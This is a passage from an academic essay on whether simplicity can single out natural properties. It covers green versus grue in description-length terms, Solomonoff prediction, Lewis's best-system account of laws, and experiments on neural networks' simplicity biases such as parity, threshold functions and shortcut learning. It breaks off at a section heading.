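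For any string x, there is a universal language in which x is simple. Take any universal language U, and let V be a language in which a program beginning with 0 prints x, while a program beginning with 1 runs the rest of itself as a U program. V is also universal. In V, the complexity of x is one bit, and the complexity of every other string is at most one bit higher than in U. If x is the definition of some gerrymandered property, that property is the simplest there is in V. The invariance theorem still holds, but an interpreter for V written in U has to contain x or a program for it, so the theorem's constant is at least roughly as large as the complexity of x in U.

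Definitions of properties are like the fixed string. The definition of green does not get longer as people observe more green things, so the constant never becomes negligible.

### Green and grue in bits

Goodman's pair is simple enough to work out in full. Take a language with three predicates: "green", "blue" and "T", for "examined before t". It also has "and", "or" and "not". That makes six symbols, and three bits are enough to label each one. A fixed word order can replace brackets, so they cost nothing. Green takes one symbol. Grue takes eight:

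(green and T) or (blue and not T)

Now take a language whose colour words are "grue" and "bleen", where a thing is bleen if it is blue and examined before t, or green and not examined before t. In that language grue takes one symbol, and green takes eight:

(grue and T) or (bleen and not T)

| Colour words in the language | Cost of green | Cost of grue |
|---|---|---|
| "green" and "blue" | 3 bits | 24 bits |
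| "grue" and "bleen" | 24 bits | 3 bits |

The gap is 21 bits in both languages, but in opposite directions. If each extra bit halves a hypothesis's prior probability, speakers of the first language start out favouring "all emeralds are green" over "all emeralds are grue" by 2²¹ to one, or about two million to one, and speakers of the second favour the grue hypothesis by the same odds.

Emeralds examined before t do not change these odds, because L(D given H) is the same for both hypotheses however many such emeralds there are. A green emerald first examined after t refutes the grue hypothesis, but there is another grue-like predicate for every later date.

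Grue needs a clause about the time t in the first language, but green needs one in the second, as Goodman pointed out. The invariance theorem doesn't settle which is simpler, because it only guarantees that description lengths in the two languages differ by at most a constant, the length of a dictionary for translating between them. That dictionary needs two definitions of eight symbols each, or 48 bits, plus a few bits to mark which definition belongs to which word. The 21-bit gap between green and grue is well within that constant.

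### Whether more data removes the problem

Solomonoff based a method of prediction on program length. The method gives each string a weight, which is a sum over the programs that make a chosen universal machine print something beginning with that string. Each program of length n adds 2^(−n) to the sum, but programs that merely extend shorter ones are left out. To predict the next symbol, the method compares the weights of the possible continuations. Shorter programs add more weight, so the method appears to formalize Occam's razor, the preference for simpler hypotheses.

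Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, discusses whether a preference for shorter programs explains why we should expect the next emerald to be green. A program that prints zeros forever is shorter than one that prints ten zeros followed by ones on a "natural" machine, but longer on a "gruesome" machine. The two machines therefore support different predictions after ten zeros.

Defenders reply that the difference disappears in the long run. Sterkenburg presents a general result that shows why. Suppose a forecaster averages the predictions of several hypotheses, giving each a starting weight w, and loses −log₂ p bits when an event to which it gave probability p occurs. Over a sequence of any length, the forecaster's total loss exceeds that of each hypothesis by at most −log₂ w bits. A hypothesis that takes L bits to state has weight 2⁻ᴸ, so the excess is at most L bits.

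For emeralds, this means that someone who starts with the "green" language can still predict well overall in a world where all emeralds are grue. Up to t they predict as well as anyone. Their loss on the first blue emerald after t is about 21 bits, because they had given it a probability of one in two million. After that they predict perfectly. The wrong language therefore does limited damage, but all of it comes at t, exactly when the choice of language matters, and the result gives no reason before t to expect green instead of grue. Neth accepts the long-run guarantee for the sake of argument but notes that worries about the short run remain.

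Neth's main objection is that no algorithm can calculate Solomonoff's weights exactly, so a real agent would need an approximation, and different approximations need not come to agree. The argument uses a construction of Putnam's that produces, for any computable method of prediction, a sequence in which each symbol is the one to which the method assigns the lower probability. The sequence is itself computable, yet the method never learns to predict it. For example, someone who treats every symbol as a fair coin toss will still give the next symbol even odds after a million zeros. Someone who started out certain of zeros will stay certain, so the two will never agree, however many zeros they both see.

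One could force the approximations to converge by allowing only those that rule out the same sequences. Neth replies that this means assuming in advance that the world does not follow certain computable patterns, which is the kind of assumption Solomonoff's method was supposed to avoid. One could also argue that an agent's real beliefs follow the uncomputable weights, and that it uses approximations only to report them. Neth doubts that a physical agent could have such beliefs.

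Sterkenburg questions whether simplicity contributes to the success of even the idealised version. The method learns every computable pattern because it gives each of them some positive weight. Many ways of distributing the weights achieve this, and one can describe the resulting predictors without mentioning short programs. Conversely, any predictor favours simplicity in some code, since one can always design a code that gives short names to whatever the predictor assigns high probability. "Prefer simple hypotheses" is therefore empty advice until someone specifies the code. Sterkenburg had already argued in *Solomonoff Prediction and Occam's Razor* that Solomonoff's method cannot justify Occam's razor, and that its apparent concept of simplicity is better understood as an assumption about effectiveness, roughly that computable methods can capture the patterns in the data.

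As far as I can see, any reason to rank green as more natural than grue has to come from the choice of language, and neither Kolmogorov's measure nor Solomonoff's provides a reason to choose one language over another.

### A theory of everything in one word

Lewis met the same difficulty in his account of laws, where true theories compete to be both simple and strong, and a stronger theory excludes more possibilities. In a passage that Sider's seminar handout quotes, Lewis notices that a clever choice of vocabulary wins this contest at once. Describe the actual world completely, and let F be a predicate that applies to all and only the things in worlds where that description is true. Then write down a single axiom:

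∀xFx

The axiom that everything is F could hardly be simpler, and it excludes every world that differs from ours in any way. It therefore implies every truth, so every true generalisation counts as a law. One of Sider's examples is that every solid lump of gold weighs less than a million pounds. This may well be true, but it looks like an accident. With F in the vocabulary, it would be as much a law as anything in physics, which is why Lewis insisted on the canonical language.

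Minimum description length seems to offer a less demanding solution. "Everything is F" is useless to someone who doesn't know what F means, so the message should also include a dictionary. The entry for F would have to contain the complete description of the world, so the axiom and dictionary together would be slightly longer than the description alone.

But the dictionary also has to be written in some language. If the receiver's language has a word for F but none for mass or charge, then F needs no entry, while "mass" and "charge" need definitions. Including the dictionary in the description length therefore counts against F only if one has already assumed that "F" needs a definition and "mass" does not.

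The difficulty also arises between theories that both look respectable. Drobňák (2019), in *Naturalness of Properties and Simplicity of Theories*, imagines a rival to current physics that fits the evidence equally well but describes the world in terms of "energetic vibrations" instead of mass, charge and spin. To use my own numbers, suppose the standard theory takes 100 symbols in its own vocabulary, the rival takes 120 in its own, and defining either vocabulary in terms of the other takes 60. In the standard vocabulary, the standard theory then takes 100 symbols and the rival 180. In the rival's vocabulary, they take 160 and 120, so each theory is simpler in its own vocabulary. Comparing 100 with 120 directly would require knowing how much a symbol in one vocabulary should count relative to a symbol in the other, and Drobňák argues that nobody could determine this without first knowing which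 theory was simpler.

Urbaniak and Leuridan (2018), in *Challenging Lewis's challenge to the best system account of lawhood*, argue that the trick does not do much harm and that one can deal with it without appealing to natural properties or making laws relative to a vocabulary.

### Letting the best theory choose its words

Perhaps the search for a good theory should also decide which properties are basic. In *The package deal account of laws and properties (PDA)*, Loewer (2020) proposes that theories compete as packages, each containing laws, fundamental properties and an arena that plays the role of space-time. The natural properties are then the fundamental properties in the best package. Loewer wants to avoid the possibility that physicists find the best possible theory and are still wrong about the laws, just because its terms don't match some metaphysically privileged list.

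The proposal gives the right result for green and grue. A theory of the whole history of the world has to cover what happens both before and after t. If emeralds, grass and leaves stay green, a package that takes "green" as basic can state each of these facts with one colour word, while one that takes "grue" as basic needs eight symbols or an extra definition. The first package is simpler and equally strong, so it ranks higher without any appeal to naturalness.

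But a package that takes F as basic beats both. Sider (2024), in *Accept no substitutes*, shows that the problem remains even if we admit only theories with the form of real physics, on the grounds that scientists would never take ∀xFx seriously. For almost any consistent theory, however many equations it has, we can use a method like the one behind Putnam's shuffled interpretations to choose meanings for its predicates that make it true in the actual world and false in all others. The reinterpreted theory is just as simple, since its sentences are the same, and no theory could be stronger, so it beats the same theory with sensible meanings.

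Defenders can add that a theory must have consequences for something we already care about. Loewer treats the positions and motions of material bodies, such as planets and pendulums, as central. "Everything is F" has no logical consequences about planets, but neither does a theory of quantum fields unless we add principles connecting fields with planets. Sider considers several ways to treat these principles.

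If a package can include any true principles without their counting against it, someone could put every truth about planets and pendulums into the principles and leave the laws almost empty. If the principles add to the package's complexity, as Loewer's demand that they be simple and systematic suggests, this move does count against the package. But then which package is best depends only on the facts about large objects and on how many things exist. Two worlds could match in these respects and differ in everything else about their particles, and the same theory would be best in both. Sider considers this too close to instrumentalism, the view that theories are only tools for predicting observations.

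The remaining option is to fix the correct principles in advance. Requiring only that they be necessarily true would allow the one-word theory again, because "If everything is F, Mars is smaller than Venus" is necessarily true, given what F means. One could require that the small-scale facts explain the large-scale ones in some deeper sense, but a metaphysical notion of explanation is hardly a weaker assumption than naturalness.

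Instrumentalism is a less serious charge against a detector than against a theory of laws, because a detector could not tell those two worlds apart in any case. The more serious problem for detection is that someone has to specify what the package must account for. Loewer chooses positions and motions, but this choice needs a reason for preferring them to some grue-like substitute for distance that changes at t. The problem of choosing a language now arises for the data instead of the theory. Sider adds that rough observations of large objects may leave very different packages tied for first place, and then there would be no fact about which properties are fundamental.

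### Laws relative to a vocabulary

Jonathan Cohen and Craig Callender avoid the choice of language by giving up the idea of a single best theory. Backmann and Reutlinger, who criticise the proposal in *Better Best Systems*, state it for the special sciences, such as biology and economics. A true generalisation is a law of such a science if it belongs to the best system relative to that science's predicates. A generalisation can then be a law relative to the vocabulary of economics but not relative to that of physics. In *Special Sciences, Conspiracy and the Better Best System Account of Lawhood* (2010), Callender and Cohen use the idea to answer the worry that such laws would require fundamental particles to conspire.

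Part of their case against Lewis is an example from particle physics, which Sider quotes. Murray Gell-Mann organised a large family of particles into a neat scheme that relied on a new property, fractional charge. Even if Gell-Mann had all the facts and reasoned perfectly, his scheme might not be a law, because nothing in Lewis's theory guarantees that fractional charge is perfectly natural.

Sider answers that good scientists can be wrong when the evidence misleads them, and that the example is hard to spell out. If fractional charge has a short definition in perfectly natural terms, one can substitute that definition, and the scheme still succeeds. If it has only an enormously long definition, it is unclear how "fractional charge" could have come to refer to that property.

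Sider objects that the relativity in the relativised account spreads to other concepts. What would have happened in other circumstances depends on the laws, causation seems to depend on them too, and most ordinary concepts involve causation. Some relativity in borderline cases would be harmless, as vagueness is, but the account allows every vocabulary. Relative to a vocabulary containing only F, every truth is a law. Relative to one with a separate predicate for each individual thing, any informative theory would be hopelessly complicated, so nothing would deserve to be called a law. Even "being hungry caused me to eat" might be true relative to one vocabulary and false relative to another.

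A defender of the account could count only vocabularies that scientists find useful. The account would then describe scientific practice quite well, but scientists' interests would determine the predicates. A detector built on this idea could show that green has a shorter description than grue in one vocabulary and a longer one in another, but it could not rank the vocabularies.

### Which words earn their keep

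In *Real Patterns* (1991), Daniel Dennett argues that data contain a real pattern if they can be compressed, meaning that some description of them is shorter than a list of every bit, whether or not anyone has found that description. One of his examples is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to the state of their neighbours. Some arrangements of five live cells, called gliders, reappear every four steps, one cell further along a diagonal.

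By a rough calculation, adding a word like "glider" to the language shortens the total description once there are three gliders to describe. On a 512 by 512 grid, the position of a cell takes 18 bits, so listing a glider's five live cells takes 90 bits. A glider can move in four directions and has four stages, so describing it with the word takes 18 bits for position and 4 for direction and stage, which saves 68 bits per glider. Defining the word takes sixteen drawings on a three by three grid, or 144 bits. Two gliders save only 136 bits, but three save 204. A thousand save nearly 68,000, far more than the bits needed to translate the definition into most other languages one might have started with.

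The invariance theorem does help here, because the number of bits saved grows with the data while the length of the translation between languages stays fixed. Green's advantage over grue doesn't grow with the data, because a speaker of the grue language can define green once, in 24 bits plus a little more to introduce a new word, and then use that word for every emerald, leaf and lawn. So compression can show that a word is worth having, even to people who started with different languages. It can't show whether the word should be a primitive or a defined term, since that choice changes the total description length only by the length of the definitions. For Lewis, the perfectly natural properties are the ones the primitives stand for. Compression is therefore better evidence of a property's eligibility than of its place in the fundamental description of the world.

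Even as a test of eligibility, description length leaves some choices open. Dennett accepted that two observers might find different patterns in the same data. One might use 10 bits to state a rule and 90 to list its exceptions, while the other uses 60 for the rule and 40 for the exceptions. Both descriptions take 100 bits, so if listing the data in full would take 1,000, both patterns are real by his standard. Dennett did not think that some deeper fact had to make one of them correct.

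The problem of choosing a language remains when the data end too soon. Suppose a record of the Game of Life ends after 9,000 steps, and a "glidock" is a glider up to step 10,000 and a motionless block of four cells from then on. Using the word "glidock" shortens the description of this record exactly as much as using "glider" does. "Glidock" has the longer definition in the language of cells, but it would have the shorter one in a language that took it as a primitive, and the record gives no reason to prefer either language.

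## Which simple functions neural networks prefer to learn

A neural network trained on the first 9,000 steps of the Game of Life will predict either a glider or a motionless block for step 10,001, depending on its learned simplicity prior. In small networks, researchers can measure this prior directly, without first choosing a language for definitions. The simplicity they find overlaps with Lewis's, but some functions with very short definitions are almost impossible for a network to learn, and some with very long definitions are easy.

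### Drawing networks at random

The cleanest experiments use untrained networks. Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, took a network with seven inputs and one output, each either 0 or 1, and two layers of forty units in between. Each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers called weights, adds up the results, and passes on the total if it is positive and zero otherwise. The seven inputs have 2⁷ = 128 possible combinations, so a table of 128 zeros and ones fully describes the network's behavior. There are 2¹²⁸ possible tables, or about 3 × 10³⁸. They set all the weights at random, recorded the resulting table, and repeated this up to ten billion times.

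The same tables kept coming up in the ten billion draws. If every table were equally likely, the draws would almost certainly all have been different. The frequencies fit a rule in which the r-th most common table has probability 1/(128 ln 2 × r), or about 1/(89r). Under this rule, the most common table turns up about once in 89 draws and the thousandth about once in 89,000. If the rule holds for every table, the probabilities span about 39 orders of magnitude. Drawing the weights from a different distribution made very little difference.

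The common tables were also simple. Valle Pérez and colleagues scored them by Lempel-Ziv complexity, which counts how many new chunks a string contains as one reads along it, and every table with a high probability had a low score. A general bound leads one to expect this:

P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f) + b)

Here K(f) is an estimate of the table's Kolmogorov complexity, and a and b depend on the network's design but not on f. The idea behind the bound is to list all the tables from most to least probable. At most 1/P tables can have a probability of P or more, so giving the position of a table with probability P takes at most about log₂(1/P) bits. Anyone who knows the network's design can reconstruct the list and look the table up. A table that comes up once in a thousand draws therefore needs only about ten bits beyond a description of the design.

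This argument rules out tables that are both complex and common, but it allows tables that are simple and rare. Valle Pérez and colleagues add that the tables one draws usually lie close to the bound, but this doesn't cover simple tables that are hardly ever drawn.

Two results are encouraging for Lewisians. How often a truth table came up also correlated with the length of its shortest Boolean expression, which is nearly Lewis's own measure. Reversing the signs of the last layer's weights turns any function into its negation, so if positive and negative weights are equally likely, a property and its negation come up equally often. This fits the Simplicity role, which implies that the two are almost equally natural.

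But networks may favour something cruder than short definitions. *Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy* (2019) reports a bias towards functions that give nearly the same answer to every input. "The first bit of the input is 1" has a very short definition but doesn't benefit from this bias, because it is true of exactly half the inputs. This bias isn't the only factor, though. Valle Pérez and colleagues found that even among functions that split the inputs exactly in half, networks generalised better on the less complex ones.

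### How strong the preference has to be

There are about 2ᴷ tables of complexity K, so complex tables vastly outnumber simple ones. Suppose a table's probability falls with complexity as 2^(−αK). All the tables of complexity K together then have a probability proportional to 2ᴷ × 2^(−αK) = 2^((1−α)K). If α is 1, every level of complexity is equally likely. If α is 0.8, the tables of complexity 100 are together about 65,000 (2¹⁶) times as likely as those of complexity 20, even though each simple table is still far more likely than each complex one.

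Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, compared networks on either side of this line. They used ten-layer networks whose units apply tanh, a smooth S-shaped function, because a wider spread of random weights makes such networks less biased towards simplicity. With a spread of 1, the networks produced tables of every level of complexity about equally often. When the spread was 8, they mostly produced complex tables, even though each of the simplest tables was still about 10²⁵ times as likely as the average table.

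The experimenters then trained both kinds of network on 64 of the 128 rows of a target table and tested them on the other 64. About 2 × 10¹⁹ tables fit any 64 rows perfectly, and choosing one of them at random predicts the remaining rows no better than guessing. The networks with the stronger bias made clearly fewer errors on simple targets, but both kinds did badly on very complex ones. Larger spreads also led to more errors on handwritten digits and small photographs.

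Surprisingly, training found each function about as often as one would by drawing networks at random and keeping those that fit the training rows. In these experiments, then, most of the prior came from the network's design and the distribution of its starting weights. Mingard and colleagues think training probably adds important biases of its own in large language models.

They also argue that, because such networks succeed on so many scientific problems, the networks' biases must "recapitulate something deep about the structure of the natural world". A believer in natural properties would welcome this conclusion. It may be true, but it is a claim about averages, and a bias can suit most of the problems people have tried and still rank particular properties very badly.

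### Parity and threshold functions

A row of switches has odd parity if an odd number of them are on. A short rule finds the parity of a row of any length by starting with "even" and changing the answer at every switch that is on. The table that lists the parity for every setting of the switches is also very regular. With 0 for even and 1 for odd, the list of answers can be built by starting with 0 and repeatedly adding a copy with the 0s and 1s swapped, which gives 01, then 0110, then 01101001. For seven switches, seven steps produce all 128 answers.

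The number of connectives needed to define parity depends on the vocabulary. With "exactly one of" as a connective, parity on seven switches takes six. Valle Pérez and colleagues measured expressions in a standard form, a string of "and" clauses joined by "or". In that form parity needs a separate clause for each of the 64 rows where it is true, for a total of 671 connectives (384 "and"s, 224 "not"s and 63 "or"s). The encouraging correlation between frequency and length of definition therefore holds for a vocabulary in which parity is one of the longest functions to define.

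Parity is very hard for neural networks to learn. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues (2017), in *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*, trained networks on the parity of a secret subset of the inputs. At around 30 inputs, the networks did no better than chance after a reasonable training time, although they had enough units to compute the answer. The secret subset was one of 2³⁰ possibilities, but Shoshani and Shamir (2025), in *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks*, prove that the difficulty remains when the target is simply the parity of all the inputs, at least for networks with one hidden layer and standard random initialization.

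Training fails on parity because of how gradient descent, the usual method, adjusts weights. It calculates whether slightly increasing each weight would raise or lower the average error, and changes the weight accordingly. Suppose a hidden unit is on for about half of all switch settings. Flipping a switch that has little weight in that unit changes the parity but usually leaves the unit on. Most of the settings that turn the unit on therefore form pairs, one odd and one even, whose effects on the average nearly cancel. With 101 switches and weights drawn from a bell curve, Shoshani and Shamir's formula implies that the remaining effect is typically below 0.00001, on a scale that goes up to 0.5, so the weights change almost at random. Because the proof's constants are loose, it applies to a thousand hidden units and a million steps only when there are at least about two thousand switches,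 though real training fails with far fewer.

Parity can be hard to learn even when training has nowhere to get trapped, because the path downhill can be almost flat. *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (2026) describes a tree-shaped model for which parity has no misleading low points, so a path leads downhill even from a half-learned state. But for n inputs, the error falls only at order n/2 or higher in the step length. Roughly, a small step of length s lowers the error by no more than about s^(n/2). With 30 inputs and a step of 0.1, that is 10⁻¹⁵.

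Threshold functions are the opposite case. A threshold function gives each input a weight, adds up the weights of the inputs that are on, and answers yes if the total exceeds a cut-off. Xie (2026) proves in *Boolean threshold functions, neuron capacity, and memory retrieval* that specifying a typical threshold function of n inputs takes about n² − log₂(n!) + 1 bits, or about 9,670 bits for 101 inputs. Yet on average, about 2n well-chosen examples, or 202 for 101 inputs, are enough to distinguish such a function from every other threshold function.

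Xie's theorem is about information, not training, but training also goes well. In a majority vote among 101 switches, for example, each switch agrees with the result about 54% of the time, so gradient descent gets a hint about every weight from the start. With parity, each switch agrees with the answer exactly half the time, so no switch gives a hint on its own. Larger networks also begin with functions like the majority vote. *SGD on Neural Networks Learns Functions of Increasing Complexity* (Kalimeris et al., 2019) found that what a network learns in the first phase of training is mostly what a simple weighted sum could have learned.

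The difference in simplicity between parity and a typical threshold function does not depend on the choice of language, unlike that between green and grue. As the number of inputs n grows, the definition of parity hardly gets longer, while that of a typical threshold function grows almost as n². Translating between two universal languages adds at most a fixed length, so with enough inputs parity is simpler in any universal language, but neural networks favor threshold functions.

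One role of naturalness supports the networks' preference for threshold functions over parity, because natural properties are supposed to make for similarity. Two rows of 101 switches can have the same parity and differ in a hundred places, while two rows that differ in only one place never have the same parity. A threshold function usually gives the same answer for rows that differ in one place. Many ordinary kinds may work like threshold functions, if being a bird, say, is a matter of having enough traits from a loosely weighted list. So learned simplicity seems closer to the Similarity role than to the Simplicity role, though similarity here means similarity between inputs.

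### Training for a short description

Ordinary training rewards accuracy but does not explicitly reward short descriptions. In *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning*, Shaw, Cohan and colleagues (2025) used an objective that adds a penalty for the description length of the weights to the penalty for errors. They trained transformers, the type of network behind current language models, to find the parity of a sequence of zeros and ones. They started one network from weights they had worked out by hand to compute parity. They then tested all the networks on sequences of unfamiliar lengths.

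| Starting weights | What training rewards | Bits to describe the network | Accuracy in training | Accuracy on unfamiliar lengths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | accuracy | not measured | 100% | 56.4% |
| Random | accuracy and brevity | 2,800,000 | 100% | 60.4% |
| Set by hand | accuracy and brevity | 870 | 100% | 100% |

The objective favoured the right network, whose description is about 3,200 times shorter than that of the network training found. But training from random starting weights never came close to the right network. A detector applied to trained networks therefore measures which functions are easy for training to reach, and the simplest available function may not be one of them.

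### Inputs as primitives

A network's inputs correspond to Lewis's perfectly natural properties, since everything else has to be built out of them. If a network has one input for color (+1 for green, −1 for blue) and another for time (+1 before t, −1 after), then green is a single input, while grue is the product of the two, also called their parity function. *Learning to Reason with Neural Networks* (2022) reports that certain networks learn functions of single inputs first, then products of two, then products of three, so such a network would learn green before grue.

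But suppose that the first input is +1 for grue and −1 for bleen. Green is then the product of the two inputs, and the same network would learn grue first. So which predicate the network learns first depends on the choice of sensor, much as which predicate is simpler to define depends on the choice of language.

A defender of naturalness can reply that nobody makes cameras that detect grue, and that such a camera would apparently need a clock. This may show that green is special, but the evidence would then come from the physics of sensors, and training a network would add nothing to it.

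Real inputs are further from Lewis's primitives than color and time. A photograph reaches a network as the brightness of each pixel. *Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity* (2022) finds that networks first use the simplest statistics of their inputs, such as averages, and only later the more complicated relations among several inputs. It is therefore easier for a network to learn whether a photograph is mostly dark than whether it shows a chair, which depends on the arrangement of many pixels. A language model's inputs are tokens, chunks of text that are often several letters long. Each token reaches the model as a single code number, so the number of letters in a word is much harder to determine from the model's input than from the letters themselves.

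### Frequency and shortcuts

Rarity matters a great deal in training, though it doesn't make gold any less natural. Gradient descent reduces the average error, so a property that matters in only one example in a thousand has little effect on the weights. Lampinen and colleagues (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, found that a feature's frequency in the training data also affects how prominent it is in the network's internal representation. Adding more pictures of gold would therefore change any ranking of properties based on their effect on the weights or their prominence in the representation.

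Which properties a network learns also depends on how well they predict the training labels. If two properties predict the labels equally well, the network can rely on the one that is easier to learn, even if the labels were meant to mark the other. Researchers call this shortcut learning. The classic demonstration is in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020), which used images that each joined a handwritten digit to a small color photograph. In the training images, each digit always appeared with the same type of photograph, so either was enough to predict the label.

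Four widely used types of network relied on the digit alone. Their answers did not change when the photographs were swapped at random, but their performance fell to chance when the digits were swapped. One of the four types reached 95.4% accuracy when trained on the photographs alone, so the photographs were not too hard to use.

*Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data* (2024) describes a version with ten digits and ten types of photograph. The labels came from the photographs, and in training each type of photograph always appeared with the same digit. The test images paired digits and photographs at random, so a network that used only the digit would be right about one time in ten. The trained network still relied mainly on the digit.

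These experiments reproduce, on a small scale, the puzzle that eligibility was meant to solve. The training labels fit "shows the digit 3" exactly as well as they fit the type of photograph that always came with a 3, so fit alone can't determine which property a network learns. These networks learn the property that is easier to read off the pixels. That ease is a poor guide to what the label means, since whoever labelled the images in the ten-digit experiment was classifying photographs.

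*A too-good-to-be-true prior to reduce shortcut reliance* goes further and treats simplicity as a warning sign. If a problem has resisted engineers for decades, a trivial solution to it probably relies on a superficial feature of the data. The paper proposes using a small network to find such shortcuts, because whatever a small network can learn is suspect. This comes close to reversing the proposed detector on hard problems, where a feature's simplicity would count against its naturalness.

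### Architecture and starting weights

A detector of naturalness should give similar results for different networks, but a network's bias towards simple functions depends on choices that engineers make for other reasons. *Neural Redshift* (2024) traces this bias to common components of networks, including ReLUs, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged. Networks built from other components can have a weaker bias, or none. The paper also finds that networks with equally complex functions can have visibly different preferences, so a single number for complexity doesn't capture which functions a design favours.

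Popular network designs also differ in which functions they prefer. In *Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions* (2022), Bhattamishra, Patel and colleagues compared the sensitivity of randomly drawn transformers and LSTMs, an older type of network for processing sequences. Sensitivity is how often changing one input changes the output. Parity has the highest possible sensitivity, because changing any single input reverses its output. Transformers were more strongly biased towards low sensitivity than LSTMs.

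Whether a network can learn a function can depend on its starting weights. Abbe, Cornacchia and colleagues (2024), in *Learning High-Degree Parities*, studied the parity of all the inputs in a network with one hidden layer. If every starting weight in that layer is either +1 or −1, the network learns parity perfectly in a manageable number of steps. If the weights are instead drawn from a normal distribution, the same network with the same training does no better than guessing. Adding a little random noise to the +1s and −1s does no harm, but the allowable amount shrinks as the number of inputs grows.

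This is because parity depends only on how many switches are on. A unit whose weights are all +1 computes this count, and one with a mixture of +1s and −1s computes a count from which the parity follows just as easily. In effect, the experimenters built the count into the network. The cancelling described above is also far less complete. With 101 inputs, about 0.04 remains instead of less than 0.00001.

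Shoshani and Shamir point out that an algorithm that always returns a given function "learns" that function at once, and that sufficiently contrived networks can learn any parity. Similarly, one can invent a programming language that gives a chosen string a one-bit name. Shoshani and Shamir conclude that one can only ask whether a function is hard for a reasonable class of learners to learn. Nobody has explained what makes a learner reasonable without relying on the kind of judgement a detector was supposed to replace.

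Some networks connect every pixel to every unit in the first layer and draw all their starting weights from the same distribution. If someone rearranges the pixels of every photograph in the same way, such a network will on average learn exactly as well as before, because nothing in its design records which pixels are neighbours. For this network, learning to detect a vertical line is no simpler than learning to detect its scrambled counterpart, which looks to a person like scattered dots. A convolutional network would learn to detect the line more easily, because its designers used their knowledge of pictures to make it examine small patches of neighbouring pixels.

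### Limits on computation

Definition length ignores how long a definition takes to apply. For example, some photographs have files that begin with a 1 when encrypted with a particular secret key. This property has a short definition, consisting of a standard encryption program and a key of perhaps 256 bits. But if the encryption is secure, no feasible learner without the key could do better than guess which photographs have the property. Ranking properties by definition length would put this one above many everyday properties, while ranking them by how easily a network learns them would put it near the bottom. The lower ranking seems right, since two photographs that share the property need have nothing else in common.

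*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) defines a measure of information based on this kind of limit. Like minimum description length, it uses the model that gives the shortest total description of the data, but it considers only models that run within a given limit on computation. Epiplexity is the amount of information in that model. Whatever the model can't predict counts as random for a learner with that limit, even if a short program generated it. One can roughly estimate epiplexity by training a network and measuring the area between its error curve and the curve's final level, so data score highly if a network keeps learning from them for a long time.

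The measure explains why large-scale objects are worth having words for. With unlimited computation, one could predict any later state of the Game of Life from the first grid and the rules, without the word "glider". Finzi and colleagues note that a learner with limited computation can't simulate every cell and does better to learn the types of object that emerge and how they move. The same may be true of cats and tables. Their definitions in terms of particles are enormous, which counts against them on Lewis's measure, but a limited learner can predict a great deal using the concepts "cat" and "table" and almost nothing using particles.

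So limits on computation sometimes improve the ranking, but they also make it depend on the learner, because data that look random to a learner with little compute may show structure to one with more. The order in which the data are presented also matters. Finzi and colleagues cite evidence that language models learn English better from left to right than from right to left, although the text contains the same information either way. In chaotic systems, where tiny differences grow quickly, a learner with limited compute has more use for long-run averages than for the exact quantities that determine what happens next. If those exact quantities are the perfectly natural ones, such a learner will rank them too low.

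Parity becomes much easier for a model that can write down intermediate steps, since each step only has to combine the answer so far with one more input. A language model can also write a short program that counts the ones. The functions that are simple for a network in one pass may therefore differ from those that are simple for the same network when it can write down intermediate steps, and a detector's designers would have to specify which kind of simplicity it measures.

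### How much of a representation a property takes up

One could also look inside a trained network to see how prominent a property is, instead of timing how fast the network learns it. If photographs of green things have very different representations from other photographs, while photographs of chairs and tables have similar ones, then greenness accounts for more of the variation in the representations than the difference between chairs and tables does. One might guess that greenness is therefore more natural, or at least more important to the network.

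Lampinen and colleagues tested that inference by training networks to report several chosen features of each input, so they knew that the networks had to compute all of them. Even after the networks had learned every feature, some features took up much more of the representation than others. A feature's share depended on how complex it was, when the network had learned it, how common it was in the data, and where it came in the sequence of outputs. One of the hard features depended on the sum of four binary values, an intermediate step that the simple features didn't need.

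Part of the cause is that networks usually learn simple features first. Lampinen and colleagues (2025) report in *Representation biases* that teaching a network the hard feature first narrows the gap but does not close it. They suggest the gap also arises because the natural ways of representing a simple linear feature are all equivalent up to a change of axes, whereas a network can represent a complicated feature in several quite different ways. For example, a network could find the parity of four switches by counting how many are on, or by comparing them in pairs and then comparing the results.

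A feature's prominence in a network's representations is therefore weak evidence of its importance and weaker evidence of its naturalness. A detector that measured prominence would partly be measuring the order in which the network learned its features.

### Whether larger and more varied training helps

One could object that shortcuts are a problem of small, artificial data sets. In the real world, digits don't always appear with the same photographs, so a model trained on enough real-world data would have to learn what the labels stand for.

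A network's prior over functions matters less as more training examples rule out the wrong functions it favors. A function that is wrong on a fraction ε of cases fits m randomly chosen examples with probability (1 − ε)ᵐ. If ε is 10%, the function has about a 1 in 38,000 chance of fitting a hundred examples. Consistent with this, Mingard and colleagues found that with more training examples, the complexity of the functions their networks learned clustered more closely around that of the target.

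For the digit shortcut, however, ε is zero on the training images, and (1 − 0)ᵐ is 1 however large m is, so more images with the same pairing would not rule it out. If one image in a hundred had a mismatched digit, the digit rule would fit a thousand random images only about once in 23,000 attempts, and a network would have to use the photographs or memorise the exceptions. But somebody has to label the mismatched images, and a person who labels them by the photograph is using the word whose meaning was in question. Data from before t also cannot separate green from grue, however varied the data are.

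More varied training is even less likely to remove the bias in representations. Lampinen and colleagues' networks already computed every feature correctly, so more examples would have had no errors to fix. *Representation biases* also cites similar findings in larger models trained on more natural data.

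## Tests where the right properties are already known

Physicists can say in advance which properties a detector should rank highly if its data are planetary orbits. Newton's theory describes orbits with short equations in terms of masses, positions, velocities and forces. By the laws criterion, these quantities should rank above any arbitrary combination of them that fits the same orbits. Newton's theory is not fundamental physics, but few would call its quantities gerrymandered. Everyday categories such as birds and furniture allow another test, because psychologists have recorded how people sort things. Agreement with those records is harder to interpret, since people's categories may reflect their own interests rather than naturalness.

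### How the inductive-bias probe works

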